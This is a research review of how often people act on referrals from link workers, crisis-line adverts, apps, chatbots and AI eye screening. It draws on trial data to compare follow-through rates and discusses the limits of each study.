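GP records in England show whether a practice made a referral, but not whether the patient took it up. Access Elemental shows what the link worker prescribed, but not whether the patient went. If the prescription field is empty, the link worker may have made no onward referral or may not have recorded it.

Since 2023, a national standard in England has required services to record patients' needs, the support offered and the outcomes. Bu and colleagues found that services don't routinely follow it. Fewer than 5% of patients in the Access Elemental data had well-being scores from both before and after social prescribing.

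Referrers often don't find out what happened to their patients. Only three of the 15 evaluations that Bickerdike and colleagues reviewed reported any such feedback to the referrer. In *Potential harms of social prescribing*, Cooper, Okeowo and colleagues (2026) examined 16 earlier reviews and found drop-out rates of 31% to 41%. Those reviews measured drop-out between different steps and contained little about its causes. Staff turnover may contribute, since patients who lose their link worker may have to start again with someone new.

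### Why some people go and others don't

*What approaches to social prescribing work, for whom, and in what circumstances?* (Husk, Blockley and colleagues, 2019) is the main attempt to explain uptake. It is a realist review, which looks for the conditions under which a programme works instead of estimating an average effect. The researchers drew on 109 studies to write 40 statements of the form "if this happens, then patients are more likely to do that", and a group of experts chose six to examine closely. Only 18 of the studies clearly involved a link worker. More than half concerned patients who went straight from primary care to an activity, usually exercise. Husk and colleagues warn that the evidence is too weak to show which approach works best, so their explanations are better read as hypotheses.

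One explanation for why patients accept a referral is that they believe it will help with the problem that brought them to the doctor. GPs in Luton told Pescheny and colleagues that the patients who refused didn't think they needed the service. One was a carer who already had plenty to do and support from elsewhere, so her refusal may have been sensible. But patients in *Measuring the iceberg* recalled agreeing to social prescribing while sceptical about it, often with little idea of what it was. Some people who accept may therefore drop out as soon as going takes any effort.

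Trust in the referrer also seems to matter. One Luton patient agreed because she had known her GP for years and trusted him to know her well. But patients differ in how much weight they give a doctor's advice. Husk and colleagues cite a study in the Netherlands in which many Dutch participants saw a GP's advice to exercise as only a recommendation, while many migrant participants joined because the GP had told them to.

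Some people accept a referral and then forget about it. A Luton patient said she had forgotten hers until the link worker called. In *Applying critical systems thinking to social prescribing*, an interviewee said much the same about a scheme that kept following up. The call also let Luton patients ask what they had agreed to, which some hadn't understood from the GP's explanation.

Practical obstacles can also keep people away. Husk and colleagues list cost, distance, transport, the time of day and whether people feel safe travelling. One Luton GP said that patients lost interest in the gym when they heard that only a few weeks would be free. One patient never started a weight management programme because nobody there got back to her. In a simple count of attendance, that would look like a lack of interest.

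Support with the first visit may help people who are nervous about walking into a room of strangers. This support can be an information sheet, a phone call or a link worker who comes along. A Luton patient who had just been to the gym said she would never have gone without her link worker. But in *Feasibility and Acceptability of Social Prescribing for Cancer Survivors*, the link worker offered to accompany people where necessary, and none of them accepted. Husk and colleagues searched more widely and found very few studies of supported first visits.

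The Luton study included only ten patients, three GPs and two link workers, and the researchers couldn't interview anyone who had refused a referral. Its notes on each patient show that nine of the ten had used at least one service the link worker suggested, but four had never gone to at least one of the others. The completion rate would therefore be 90% if it counted people who used any suggested service, but much lower if it counted referrals.

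### Whether a doctor's referral brings people back

*Once is rarely enough* (Golubinski, Wild and colleagues, 2020) is a rare numerical test of whether it matters who makes the referral. It used visitor records from a free health advice centre in a district of northern Germany. Of 1,734 visitors, 622 had a doctor's referral and 1,112 had come on their own initiative. Over the next three months, those with a doctor's referral made 17% more return visits than the others, after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, distance from the centre and two common reasons for coming.

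Among people who came about a psychological concern, however, combining the study's estimates suggests that those with a doctor's referral made about 38% fewer return visits than those who came on their own. The size of that difference is very uncertain because this group had fewer than 100 people, about 5% of visitors. It is still a reason not to assume that a doctor's recommendation helps as much with mental health as with weight or diet.

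The study can't show whether a doctor's referral gets people to a service, because the data include only people who had already visited once. Referred patients who did come may also have had greater needs. The researchers found no significant differences in health between the two groups, but they had health data for only 197 people. When they counted visits over five or six months instead of three, the adjusted effect was no longer statistically significant.

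### How far this applies to an AI

A chatbot doesn't have a GP's authority or, in most cases, a link worker to take over. The lack of a link worker probably matters more. In the German study, the difference associated with a doctor's referral was modest and may not have lasted. In Bu and colleagues' 2024 study, people referred by doctors and other health staff were less likely to get an onward prescription than people who came by other routes, such as schools, charities or their own initiative. These groups differ in many ways, so this doesn't show that a doctor's referral discourages people, but it suggests that people can get as far as an onward prescription without one.

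Link workers do work that a chatbot's reply usually leaves to the user. They make the first call, remind people who have forgotten, find a group that is open and affordable, and sometimes go along. The 90% contact rate largely reflects that effort, so there is little reason to expect a similar rate when a chatbot only names a service. Even the 21% to 49% from the local projects is probably too high for simple signposting. Some chatbot users could be exceptions, since someone who asks where to get debt advice may be more determined than a patient whose GP raises the idea unexpectedly. None of these studies tested a referral from software, so they can't show how much the missing help or the user's determination would matter.

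A chatbot can still copy some of the practices that seem to help. It can ask what the person wants before suggesting anything, explain what will happen at a first visit, and check the cost and opening hours. Where social prescribing accepts self-referrals, it could also suggest a link worker instead of a particular club or charity. The user would then only have to contact the link worker, who would take over the search but may already have 300 other cases a year.

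## What people do after software gives them a crisis line

Few researchers have followed people after software gave them the number of a crisis line, and most of those who did were testing adverts or simple scripted apps, not chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT. Most of the follow-through rates run from under 1% to nearly half, although in one small study nobody reported using a crisis service after the referral. The lowest rate in that range is calls divided by the number of times Google displayed an advert, and the highest is the share of people answering an app's follow-up question who said they had tried a crisis service. The evidence on chatbots like ChatGPT consists of small surveys and some reports from helplines, none of which gives a follow-through rate.

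### Calls from a search advert

Only one of these studies counted calls. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) describes a campaign that ran across the United States for 16 days in October and November 2019. The advert appeared when someone searched for any of 28 suicide-related terms or something close to them. Thirteen of the terms expressed suicidal thoughts outright, and seven named a method or a place. Clicking the advert opened a simple page with a link to the national suicide hotline.

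Google displayed the advert 16,505 times, which led to 664 clicks (4.0% of displays) and 101 calls (15.2% of clicks, or 0.61% of displays). Each call cost $13.57 in advertising. Onie and colleagues point out that the advert's success rate was about five times the average for Google adverts, but that average covers every kind of business, so it is a weak benchmark for an advert aimed at people in distress.

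The 0.61% is probably lower than the share of people who called. Someone who searched five times and then called once would count as one success in five. For some suicide-related searches, Google also shows a banner with the hotline number at the top of the page, and anyone who called from the banner would count as a failure for the advert. But the campaign had no comparison group, so some of the 101 callers might have found the number anyway. The count also doesn't show how many of the callers got an answer.

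A second campaign, in Australia in March 2022, used a wider range of search terms, including "debt", and led to a website with stories from people who had been suicidal, calming activities and links to support services. Out of 120,881 displays, 1,419 (1.17%) led to a conversion. The researchers counted a conversion if someone clicked a link to call a service, clicked a "get help" button, downloaded a file or spent more than two minutes on the site. The 1.17% is not comparable with the 0.61%, because it could include people who read a story for three minutes and contacted nobody.

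### A barrier-reduction message on Koko

The highest rate comes from Koko, an anonymous app where users post about stressful situations and help each other see them differently. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) tested whether a short message could get more users in crisis to contact a service. Morris co-founded Koko, so he had an interest in the result.

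In the trial, Koko randomly assigned each of the 39,450 people who joined in August and September 2017 to one of two versions of the app. Of these people, 29,304 wrote at least one post. Software checked the posts, with human moderators deciding uncertain cases, and flagged 1,580 people as possibly in crisis. All 1,580 saw a list of crisis services chosen for their country and problem.

The control group then carried on using the app. The others first answered a question: "Be honest, how likely are you to try the resources I just shared?" Those who said "very likely" also carried on. The rest got a barrier-reduction message, in which the app asked why they might not use the resources and responded to their reason. For example, users who feared that a helpline would call the police could read that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

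Five hours later, Koko asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services, and 652 people (41.3%) answered. Among those who answered, 48.9% of the group with the extra step said they had, compared with 39.8% of the control group. If everyone who didn't answer had tried none, the rates would be 20.5% and 16.1%.

Users' predictions were a poor guide to what they did. Only 21.8% of those asked said they were very likely to use the services, and 69.0% of these later reported doing so, compared with 43.3% of the others. Because the second group was much larger, it accounted for about 110 of the 159 people who reported trying a service. An app that stopped suggesting services to reluctant users might therefore miss many of the people who would have gone on to seek help. The trial can't show how many of them would have sought help without the message, because Koko didn't ask the control group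 for a prediction.

The reluctant users gave these reasons, and could choose more than one:

| Reason for not using a crisis service | Share of reluctant users |
|---|---|
| Just want to chat | 53.1% |
| Don't want the police called | 42.5% |
| Thoughts are too intense | 30.7% |
| Don't trust professionals | 19.7% |
| Don't have a phone | 13.7% |

Most of these reasons are about what would happen during or after the conversation. Only the last is about access, and texting a crisis line from a borrowed laptop might not solve it. Jaroszewski and colleagues had built the menu by sorting 245 earlier users' explanations for ignoring the services. They left out one of the most common explanations, that the person wasn't really in danger and could handle things alone, because they couldn't tell which users were wrong about this and didn't want to seem dismissive.

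### How far to trust the Koko rates

The follow-up question was whether people had *tried* any of the services, not whether they had completed the contact, so someone who texted a crisis line and left before getting a reply could truthfully say yes. Users in both groups named a crisis text line more than three times as often as a suicide hotline, but the service is listed as unknown for over 40% of those who said they had tried one.

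About a third of the 1,580 flagged users told Koko that they weren't in crisis, either because the software had misread their post or because the post was about someone else. Yet when Koko followed up, 40.7% of those who said the software had misread their post reported using a crisis service, as did 47.8% of those who had posted about someone else. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that some of these people were in crisis but denied it. That is plausible, since someone afraid of the police has a reason to deny it. Those who had posted about a friend may also have contacted a service on the friend's behalf. But some users may have said yes without contacting anyone, which would make both rates too high.

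### The same idea on a Dutch helpline's website

A Dutch trial of a similar message found no increase in use. The Dutch suicide prevention helpline, 113, offers an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts that about 3,800 people complete each month. Around 70% of them score above the threshold for severe suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, 2024) reports an attempt to raise that share.

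The trial ran from October to December 2022 and included only people who scored above the threshold and had not said they were very likely to contact the helpline. The researchers asked all 1,222 participants why they might not want to talk to a counsellor, and all but 22 chose a reason from a menu. The trial assigned half of the participants to a reply written for their reason, with a quotation from someone who had sought help and two from counsellors, and the other half to the standard advice to get in touch. At the end, participants could press "exit" or "helpline".

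Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those given the tailored reply pressed the helpline button, compared with 35.7% of those given the standard advice. A difference of this size could easily be chance. The tailored reply did increase how likely people said they were to contact the helpline, from an average of 2.41 to 2.78 on a five-point scale, compared with a rise from 2.40 to 2.55 in the other group. Because the helpline is anonymous, nobody knows whether any of them got in touch later, or how many of those who pressed the button talked to a counsellor.

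The reasons were unlike those on Koko, partly because the menu was different and participants could choose only one:

| Reason for not talking to a counsellor | Share of both groups combined |
|---|---|
| My problems aren't serious enough | 27% |
| The helpline can't help me | 21% |
| Scared to talk about my feelings | 19% |
| Would rather solve it myself | 12% |
| Scared that people will find out | 11% |
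| Other reasons | 10% |

So the most common reason, among people who had all just scored in the severe range, was that their problems weren't serious enough.

The use of the button in both groups deserves more attention than the small difference between them. About a third of those who finished the trial pressed it, and the rate would still be 22% if every dropout were counted as not pressing it. That is more than double the usual share who go on to the contact page, even though the trial left out the people most likely to call. Some of the increase may reflect who volunteers for a study. But unlike people who take the ordinary self-test, everyone who finished the trial had to say what was stopping them and then choose between leaving and the helpline. A helpline could test those two features cheaply by adding them to the ordinary self-test for a random half of visitors.

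### Why the two trials disagree

The control groups may explain much of the disagreement. Koko's control group got only a list of services, so the trial tested the combined effect of asking people for their reasons and replying to them. In the Dutch trial, both groups chose a reason, so it tested only whether a tailored reply works better than a standard one. If being asked is what leads people to use a service, Koko would show a gain and the Dutch trial wouldn't. Consistent with this explanation, neither the reasons Koko users explored nor the number of them detectably affected whether they later used a service, although the groups were too small to settle the matter.

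The trials also measured different things at different times. The typical Koko user answered the follow-up question about 11 hours after seeing the list, while the Dutch trial recorded a click within minutes. Someone who texted a crisis line that evening would count as a success on Koko but not in the Dutch trial. The rise in the Dutch participants' stated likelihood of contact is consistent with some of them acting later, but it is weak evidence because a friendly message may make people's answers more agreeable without changing what they do.

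The same wish to be agreeable could have produced part of Koko's gain. Users who had just discussed crisis services with the app may have felt more pressure to say they had tried one. The Dutch result is based on clicks, which don't have this problem, so there is reason to give it more weight than its shorter time limit alone would suggest.

The people and their reasons differed too. Koko's users were young, with an average age of about 18 in a separate survey, and many had worries that facts could ease, such as the fear of a police visit. The Dutch participants were already on the helpline's website, so they had less to learn about it. Their most common reason was close to the one the Koko researchers had left out because they saw no safe way to contradict it.

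Chance may explain some of the remaining difference between the two results. Given the statistical uncertainty, the Koko result is compatible with a true gain of about 1 to 18 percentage points, and the Dutch result with anything from a loss of 9 or 10 points to a gain of about 4. A true gain of 1 to 4 points would therefore fit both, if a click and a reported attempt are similar enough to compare. Anyone adding such a message to a chatbot could reasonably plan for a gain of about that size, though they may find none.

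### Two later tests with opposite results

One further study of automated messages found a very large effect and another found no use of crisis services, so the two don't resolve the disagreement.

The large effect comes from *Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023). Social media platforms sent users they had flagged as possibly in crisis to Koko, which randomly gave them either the 988 hotline or a one-minute exercise with further support. Of those who got the exercise, 78.0% said they had used the resources provided, compared with 38.6% of those who got only the hotline. The exercise group also reported a larger fall in hopelessness ten minutes later.

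The 78.0% may include people who didn't contact a human, because Cohen and colleagues counted use of any resource a person had been given, and the exercise group may have been given more than a crisis line. The trial was also small. The published percentages and test result match 71 of 91 people in the exercise group and 34 of 88 in the hotline group. Morris was again one of the researchers. The hotline group's rate is more informative because it is very close to the 39.8% in the first Koko trial. It seems that about four in ten Koko users who answer a follow-up question say they have used a service that the app simply listed.

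In the other study, nobody did. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) adapted the Koko message for 74 US adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the past week. The team included Jaroszewski and Nock, who had worked on the first Koko trial. Participants answered six short surveys a day on their phones for two weeks. If they rated their intent to kill themselves above 1 on a 0-to-10 scale, ResourceBot asked whether they were having a hard time, offered crisis services and responded to their reasons for not using them.

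The app sent ResourceBot to 36 people a total of 221 times, and they opened it and responded 192 times. They answered a follow-up survey an hour later 165 times and never reported using a crisis service. The most common reasons they gave were that a crisis service wouldn't have helped (46%) and that they had handled things alone (42%).

These participants knew more about crisis lines than most people do, and many had a low opinion of them. A third had called one before, and on average they rated its helpfulness 1.1 out of 5. Those who had texted one rated it 1.2. Before the two weeks began, 49 of the 74 gave "they would not help" as a reason not to contact a crisis line in future. Correcting a misconception can do little for someone who has tried a crisis line and found it useless, and few participants shared the fear of police that Koko's users had.

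The design may have lowered the rate further. Coppersmith and colleagues had set a low threshold so that more people would see the tool, and some people may not have needed a crisis line when they saw it. The messages also stayed the same each time, so people could get used to them, and the one-hour wait was short. A separate daily survey did record three occasions when someone had used a crisis resource that day. One was a call to a crisis line, one was group therapy, and the third person couldn't remember what they had used.

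ResourceBot also shows that clicks can be a misleading measure of follow-through. The app always offered a list of crisis services, and participants viewed information about a service 199 times, but the surveys recorded only three uses of any crisis resource. Some participants were probably just looking around. A developer who counted those views as successes would have reported that the feature was popular.

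### Whether people at higher risk respond less

People with stronger suicidal thoughts tend to be less willing to seek help, which psychologists call help negation. If this applied strongly to referrals from software, average follow-through rates would overstate how often those at greatest risk act on them. The evidence for this is mixed.

The Australian adverts seem to support it. People clicked on 3.5% of the adverts that appeared after an explicit search such as "I want to die", compared with 5.1% after searches that suggested distress without mentioning suicide and 6.3% after searches for help. But explicit searches are probably also the most likely to bring up Google's hotline banner, so some of these people may have needed the advert less. Those who did click were more likely to do something on the website that counted as a conversion (31%, against 22% for the searches that suggested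 distress), so about 1.1% of displays led to a conversion in both groups.

In the trials, risk seemed to make little difference to how people responded to a referral. Koko users with a suicide plan or a past attempt were about as likely as others to say they would use a service, and the researchers found no sign that the message worked less well for them. In the Dutch trial, the severity of someone's suicidal thoughts didn't predict whether they pressed the helpline button, although all the participants had severe thoughts. ResourceBot's participants gave similar reasons for refusing whether their intent was low or high. However, the Koko users who never answered the follow-up question were slightly more likely to be at high risk, so the trial may have missed some of the people who withdrew most. These results give designers little reason to expect a referral to fail just because someone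 is at high risk.

### After a conversation with a large language model

None of the studies so far involved a chatbot that can hold an open conversation. The closest evidence is the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, who also asked their 53 respondents what they did after turning to a chatbot in a crisis. About 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. Another 22% used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested, and 16% went to sleep.

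None of the 53 respondents reported contacting a helpline, although some of their chatbots had repeatedly recommended one. One respondent wrote that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", found this frustrating, and went to sleep without calling. Another used the chatbot to get through the night and called their regular therapist in the morning. Going by these accounts, people may be more willing to contact someone they already know than a stranger at a crisis line.

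The zero is hard to interpret because the survey doesn't show how many of the 53 had been given a helpline. Only four said active suicidal thoughts had led them to the chatbot. Many of the others had come after an argument or because they felt overwhelmed, when a crisis line might not have been the obvious next step. More than half had never tried a helpline in any crisis, and only three said they would often or always be likely to use one. The survey was also about AI, so someone who had spoken to a chatbot briefly and then had a long call with a helpline might not have thought of the experience as being about AI.

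Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a rate like Koko's. If 40% of people contacted a crisis line after a chatbot recommended it, and only ten of the respondents had received that recommendation, the chance that none of them made contact would be about 0.6%. The result is consistent with a rate of a few percent. Even if all 53 had received a referral, zero contacts would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. The survey is too small to support Ajmani and colleagues' conclusion that sending users to a helpline doesn't get them there, but it is reasonable to infer that such contacts are uncommon among people like these respondents, most of whom were satisfied with the chatbot.

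If people who would tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts would also tell a human, a referral would direct them to help they were already willing to seek. Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, asked 58 people with significant depression or anxiety where they would turn. On average, they said they were less likely to turn to a chatbot than to friends and family or to professionals.

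Heo and colleagues found no clear connection between people's willingness to use a chatbot and their willingness to turn to professionals or people they knew. Those more willing to use a chatbot were also more willing to use anonymous online sources. After the researchers adjusted for general willingness to seek help, people who were keener on chatbots were less inclined to turn to friends but more inclined to turn to a partner. With only 58 participants, the study could have missed a modest connection, and the patterns for particular sources may be due to chance. It also asked about intentions, which were a poor guide to behaviour on Koko. The results are mainly a reason not to assume that someone who confides in a chatbot is either close to calling a human or determined to avoid one.

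### Callers who say ChatGPT sent them

Some people do contact a helpline after a chatbot suggests it. Better Internet for Kids' *Latest helpline trends quarter 4 2025* reports that many callers to Insafe, a network of European helplines for online problems, said AI tools, particularly ChatGPT, had referred them. The report covers 32 helplines in 29 countries, which received just under 15,000 contacts about online problems between October and December 2025. About 7% of the network's contacts concerned suicide or self-harm, and many more were about cyberbullying, fraud or sexual extortion, so some of the AI referrals were probably for problems other than a suicidal crisis.

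In India, P Jawahar Lal Nehru, a senior psychologist at the Hyderabad centre of the national mental health line Tele-MANAS, described similar calls to the news site South First (*Youngsters turn to AI for mental health*, 2026). Callers tell the centre that they talked everything through with ChatGPT, sometimes for hours, and that it "finally suggested" the number. These callers reached a counsellor, so they count as completed referrals if they discussed what led them to call.

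Some callers to the National Association for People Abused in Childhood, a British charity, have also said that ChatGPT sent them. eWeek's *ChatGPT as a First Step in Reporting Organised and Ritual Abuse* (2026) reports that the charity's chief executive, Gabrielle Shaw, told the Guardian this had happened over the previous six to 12 months. These callers had been using ChatGPT for "therapy and exploration". Shaw linked the calls to a sustained rise in reports of ritual abuse. People who expect not to be believed may find it easier to tell a person after trying out the words on a chatbot.

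None of these organisations has published a count of callers sent by AI. The available numbers measure other things. For example, the Irish Examiner's *ChatGPT driving rise in reports of ‘satanic’ organised ritual abuse, say experts* reports that 1,310 of 36,700 calls over nine years mentioned organised ritual abuse. Total call volumes wouldn't show how many callers AI sent either. Calls to the Tele-MANAS service in Telangana, the state that includes Hyderabad, fell from 71,427 in 2024 to 60,306 in 2025, but referrals from ChatGPT could have risen over the same period.

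Even an exact count would not give a completion rate, because a helpline hears only from the people who call. Suppose 300 callers in a month say ChatGPT sent them. If ChatGPT had shown the number to 1,000 people, the completion rate would be 30%. If it had shown it to 100,000, the rate would be 0.3%. A rising count could mean that a larger share of people are following the advice, or just that more people are using ChatGPT.

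The count would also miss callers who don't say how they found the number, and include some who would have called anyway. Helplines can identify more of the callers they miss by asking everyone or by searching their records. *Natural Language Processing Analysis of Discussions about Chatbots In Crisis Conversations* (Olson, Madeira and Zuromski, 2026) examined what people said about chatbots in more than 12,000 conversations with the US service Crisis Text Line in 2025. Such an analysis could estimate what share of texters came from a chatbot. To learn what share of chatbot users who saw the number went on to text, researchers would also need the chatbot company's count of those users.

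### Why the rates run from under 1% to nearly half

The table reports the main results for two groups. The first includes only people who clicked, answered a follow-up question or finished the trial. The second includes everyone who got the referral, and people who dropped out or didn't answer count as not having used the referral. For the advert, both groups are made up of displays or clicks instead of people.

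| Study and version | What counted as use | Rate among those who went some way | Rate among everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onie and colleagues, US advert | A call to the hotline | 15.2% | 0.61% |
| Jaroszewski and colleagues, list only | Saying they had tried a service | 39.8% | 16.1% |
| Jaroszewski and colleagues, list and extra step | Saying they had tried a service | 48.9% | 20.5% |
| Van der Burgt, standard advice | Pressing the helpline button | 35.7% | 23.5% |
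| Van der Burgt, tailored reply | Pressing the helpline button | 33.1% | 20.0% |
| Coppersmith and colleagues, ResourceBot | Saying they had used a service an hour later | 0% | 0% |

The 48.9% rate is about 80 times the 0.61% rate, but the two come from different columns. Among those who went some way, the advert's rate is 15.2%, about a third of 48.9%. Much of the contrast between "almost nobody calls" and "nearly half seek help" therefore comes from which group each rate starts with.

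The studies' different definitions of use explain much of the remaining difference. The advert study counted phone calls to one hotline, while Koko's users could say yes after texting, calling or trying any other service on the list. Only about 32 of the 1,580 flagged Koko users (2%) said they had used a suicide hotline. The true share could be higher, since many users didn't answer and many of the services used are unknown. Still, 2% is much closer to the advert's 0.61% than 16% or 20% is. It also suggests that a referral with only a phone number leaves out texting, the option young people use most. ResourceBot's participants also preferred texting, choosing text services 81 times and phone services 19 times.

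The remaining gap is probably due to how each referral reached people. A search advert has to compete with the rest of the page, and some of the people searching may be students or worried relatives. Koko's list appeared in a conversation, right after someone had written about their own distress. A chatbot's referral is more like Koko's, which is a reason to expect more than 0.61%. But a chatbot user can keep talking to the chatbot instead, and on Koko, people's most common reason for refusing a crisis service was that they just wanted to chat.

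Koko's control group is the closest comparison for a chatbot that only lists crisis services. In that group, 40% of those who answered said they had tried a service. The rate for the whole group falls to 16% if the others did not try one. Both figures rely on self-reports, and the survey by Ajmani and colleagues suggests a much lower rate. Until a chatbot company publishes its own follow-up data, anyone planning such a referral would do better to assume a rate below 16% than one near 40%.

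## What people do after an AI sends them to a clinic or an adviser

Clinics can check their records to see whether a referred patient arrived, while crisis lines rarely know which callers were sent by software. In six studies of AI eye screening for people with diabetes, 36% to 89% of patients referred after screening went to the appointment. Most of these rates are well above those for crisis lines, but the patients had just had a medical test, and clinics often helped them to come back. There is less evidence about chatbots. In a Chinese trial of a vaccine chatbot, about half of the parents offered it said they had consulted a health professional within two weeks, although only 1.3% had got their daughter vaccinated.

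### Eye screening in one visit

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage is the leading cause of blindness among working-age adults, but early treatment can often stop it from getting worse. People with diabetes therefore need regular eye exams, which usually require a separate appointment with an eye specialist. With AI screening, staff photograph the retina during an ordinary diabetes appointment and software reads the image immediately. Only patients with a positive result, or in some programmes an unreadable image, need to see a specialist.

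*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 164 US patients aged 8 to 21. One group had an AI eye exam during their visit. The other got a referral to an eye specialist and a scripted explanation of why the exam mattered. All 81 patients in the AI group had their eyes examined, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group within six months. This effect, the largest in any of the eye studies, came from making the first referral unnecessary.

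The software flagged 25 of the 81 patients. Staff told them the result immediately and explained it, and 16 of them (64%) saw an eye specialist within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this 64% with the 22% in the other group, but the 25 had just learned that they might have eye disease, whereas the 82 in the other group had only heard that people with diabetes should get checked. Counting everyone, 20% of the AI group and 22% of the other group saw a specialist, so the AI changed which young people went but didn't send more of them.

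Follow-through is useful if the people who go need care, but the 64% rate counts visits after false alarms as well as visits by people who needed treatment. A retina specialist who reviewed the AI group's images judged that the software had caught every case of eye disease but had correctly cleared only 78.9% of healthy patients. Those figures fit 10 patients with disease and 15 false alarms, so more than half of the AI's referrals may have been needless. The 64% rate doesn't show how many of those 10 patients saw a specialist. In the comparison group, none of the 18 patients who saw a specialist had eye disease.

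The group was also so small that the true rate could be anywhere from 43% to 81%. At least one of the researchers had ties to Digital Diagnostics, which makes the software.

### How much of the gain comes from the AI

A trial in Rwanda came closer to separating the effect of the AI from the effect of a fast result. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial in a review of all six studies. The software had flagged every patient in the trial for referral. The researchers gave 136 patients that result immediately, in a colour-coded report. The other 139 waited three to five days for a human to grade their images, and then got their results by text message and phone.

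Of the patients who got an immediate result, 51.5% completed the referral, compared with 39.6% of those who waited. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 24 percentage points. Speed may not explain all of it, because the first group got an AI's reading in person, while the second got a human's reading remotely. To test speed alone, a study would have to delay the AI's result by a few days for some patients, or have a human grade some images on the spot.

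The other studies are harder to interpret because the comparison groups and the extra help varied. The Thai comparison group has two rates because Leigh and colleagues report one in a table and a different one in their text.

| Study | What the comparison group got | Extra help in the AI group | Completion with AI | Completion in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, young people (Wolf and colleagues) | Advice to have an eye exam | Explanation of the result | 64% | 22% |
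| US, primary care | Routine referral for an eye exam | Phone call to book | 55.4% | 18.7% |
| US, university programme | Result from a human grader | None | 35.5% | 12.0% |
| Rwanda | Result from a human grader after 3 to 5 days | None | 51.5% | 39.6% |
| China | Result from a human grader | Report with treatment advice | 77.8% | 58.4% |
| Thailand | Result from a human grader | Text message reminders | 89.1% | 70.9% or 77.3% |

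AI screening raised referral completion by an average of 24 percentage points, or about one extra completed referral for every four patients referred. The gains were largest, at 42 and 37 points, in the two studies that compared patients who tested positive with everyone who had been due an eye exam. In the four studies where humans graded the comparison group's images, the gains were about 12 to 24 points.

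Three of those four studies did not randomise patients, so other changes at the clinics could explain some of the gain. The US university programme, for example, compared the patients it screened with AI with people it had screened in the previous 18 months. It also counted only appointments at the university's own eye institute, so both of its rates may be too low.

*Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a 2025 analysis of four of the studies, concludes that instant results are the most likely cause of the higher uptake. Leigh and colleagues are more cautious, and point out that a human grader could also give an instant result. Few clinics have a grader on hand, though, so the AI's main contribution may be making instant results affordable. None of the six studies shows that patients are more willing to follow a referral because it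 came from an AI.

A larger trial may narrow the uncertainty about the Rwandan result. *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* describes a planned trial of 2,364 participants, in which one group gets an AI result and counselling immediately and the other gets both by phone, typically two to four weeks later. The trial will mainly measure attendance among people who actually have disease that needs a specialist, so false alarms can't inflate the result. But the groups also differ in how they receive counselling, so this trial, like the Rwandan one, can't isolate the effect of speed.

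Here too, the measured rate depends on how long a study follows patients. In the US primary care study, 32.6% of patients saw a specialist within three months and 55.4% within a year.

### A chatbot that refers people to therapy

NHS Talking Therapies is England's free programme for anxiety and depression, and most of its patients refer themselves. Some of its services use a chatbot called Limbic Access, which opens when someone visits the service's website. The chatbot checks whether the person is eligible, collects their details, asks about their symptoms and adds the referral to the service's records. At some services, the person can then book an assessment in the same conversation. If someone reports a high risk of suicide, the chatbot directs them to emergency services and alerts the therapy service, according to *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience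 and preparedness*.

This is a direct referral, so the person doesn't have to phone anyone, which some users valued. But the users had already looked up a therapy service, so they were probably more determined to get help than someone who is only talking to ChatGPT about a bad week.

Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment*, compared 14 services that introduced Limbic with 14 similar services that did not, covering about 129,400 patients in total. From the three months before the launch to the three months after, total referrals rose 15% at the services with Limbic and 6% at the others.

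These figures count referrals the services received, which come before assessment and treatment. Habicht and colleagues also compared how the percentage of people assessed changed at the two sets of services, and found no significant difference. If the percentage stayed the same, the number of people assessed would have grown roughly in line with referrals. However, a study of 28 services could have missed a modest fall in the percentage.

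The study also states that about 14,000 additional patients "have found their way into treatment" because of the chatbot. That number is about 9% of the 157,000 people who had used Limbic by then, which matches the 9-point difference between the two increases in referrals. It is therefore a rough estimate of extra referrals, not of extra people treated. Nationally, 31% of referrals to Talking Therapies in 2021–22 dropped off the waiting list before treatment. At that rate, fewer than 10,000 of the 14,000 would have started treatment.

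Five of the study's six authors worked for Limbic and held shares in it, and the sixth was a paid consultant to the company.

### Whether Limbic's patients are more likely to stay

A second study, *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023), followed patients further. It covered 64,862 patients at nine services run by one provider. About a third had used Limbic, and the others had come by phone, web form, GP referral or another route. Limbic's patients waited 15.2 days for an assessment and 21.9% of them dropped out, compared with 17.4 days and 26.7% for the others.

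Limbic's patients had a lower dropout rate, but that doesn't establish that they were more likely to show up. Rollwage and colleagues meant to count dropouts at any point, but their statistical test for dropout has the same sample size, about 33,000, as their analysis of patients who had started treatment. Both dropout rates may therefore exclude everyone who never started treatment.

Patients also chose their own route, and those who chose Limbic had slightly milder problems. Rollwage and colleagues adjusted for severity, but had no information on the age, sex or ethnicity of patients who took other routes. Among patients who finished treatment, 58% of those who used Limbic recovered, compared with 27.4% of the others. A better referral form seems unlikely to double the recovery rate, which suggests that the two groups differed in other ways.

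Rollwage and colleagues attribute much of this benefit to the clinical questions that Limbic asks before the assessment. But about 3% of Limbic's patients skipped some or all of those questions, and among them, 46.9% of those who finished treatment still recovered. So most of the difference between Limbic's patients and the others remained without the full set of answers, probably because people willing and able to refer themselves through a chatbot also tend to do better in therapy.

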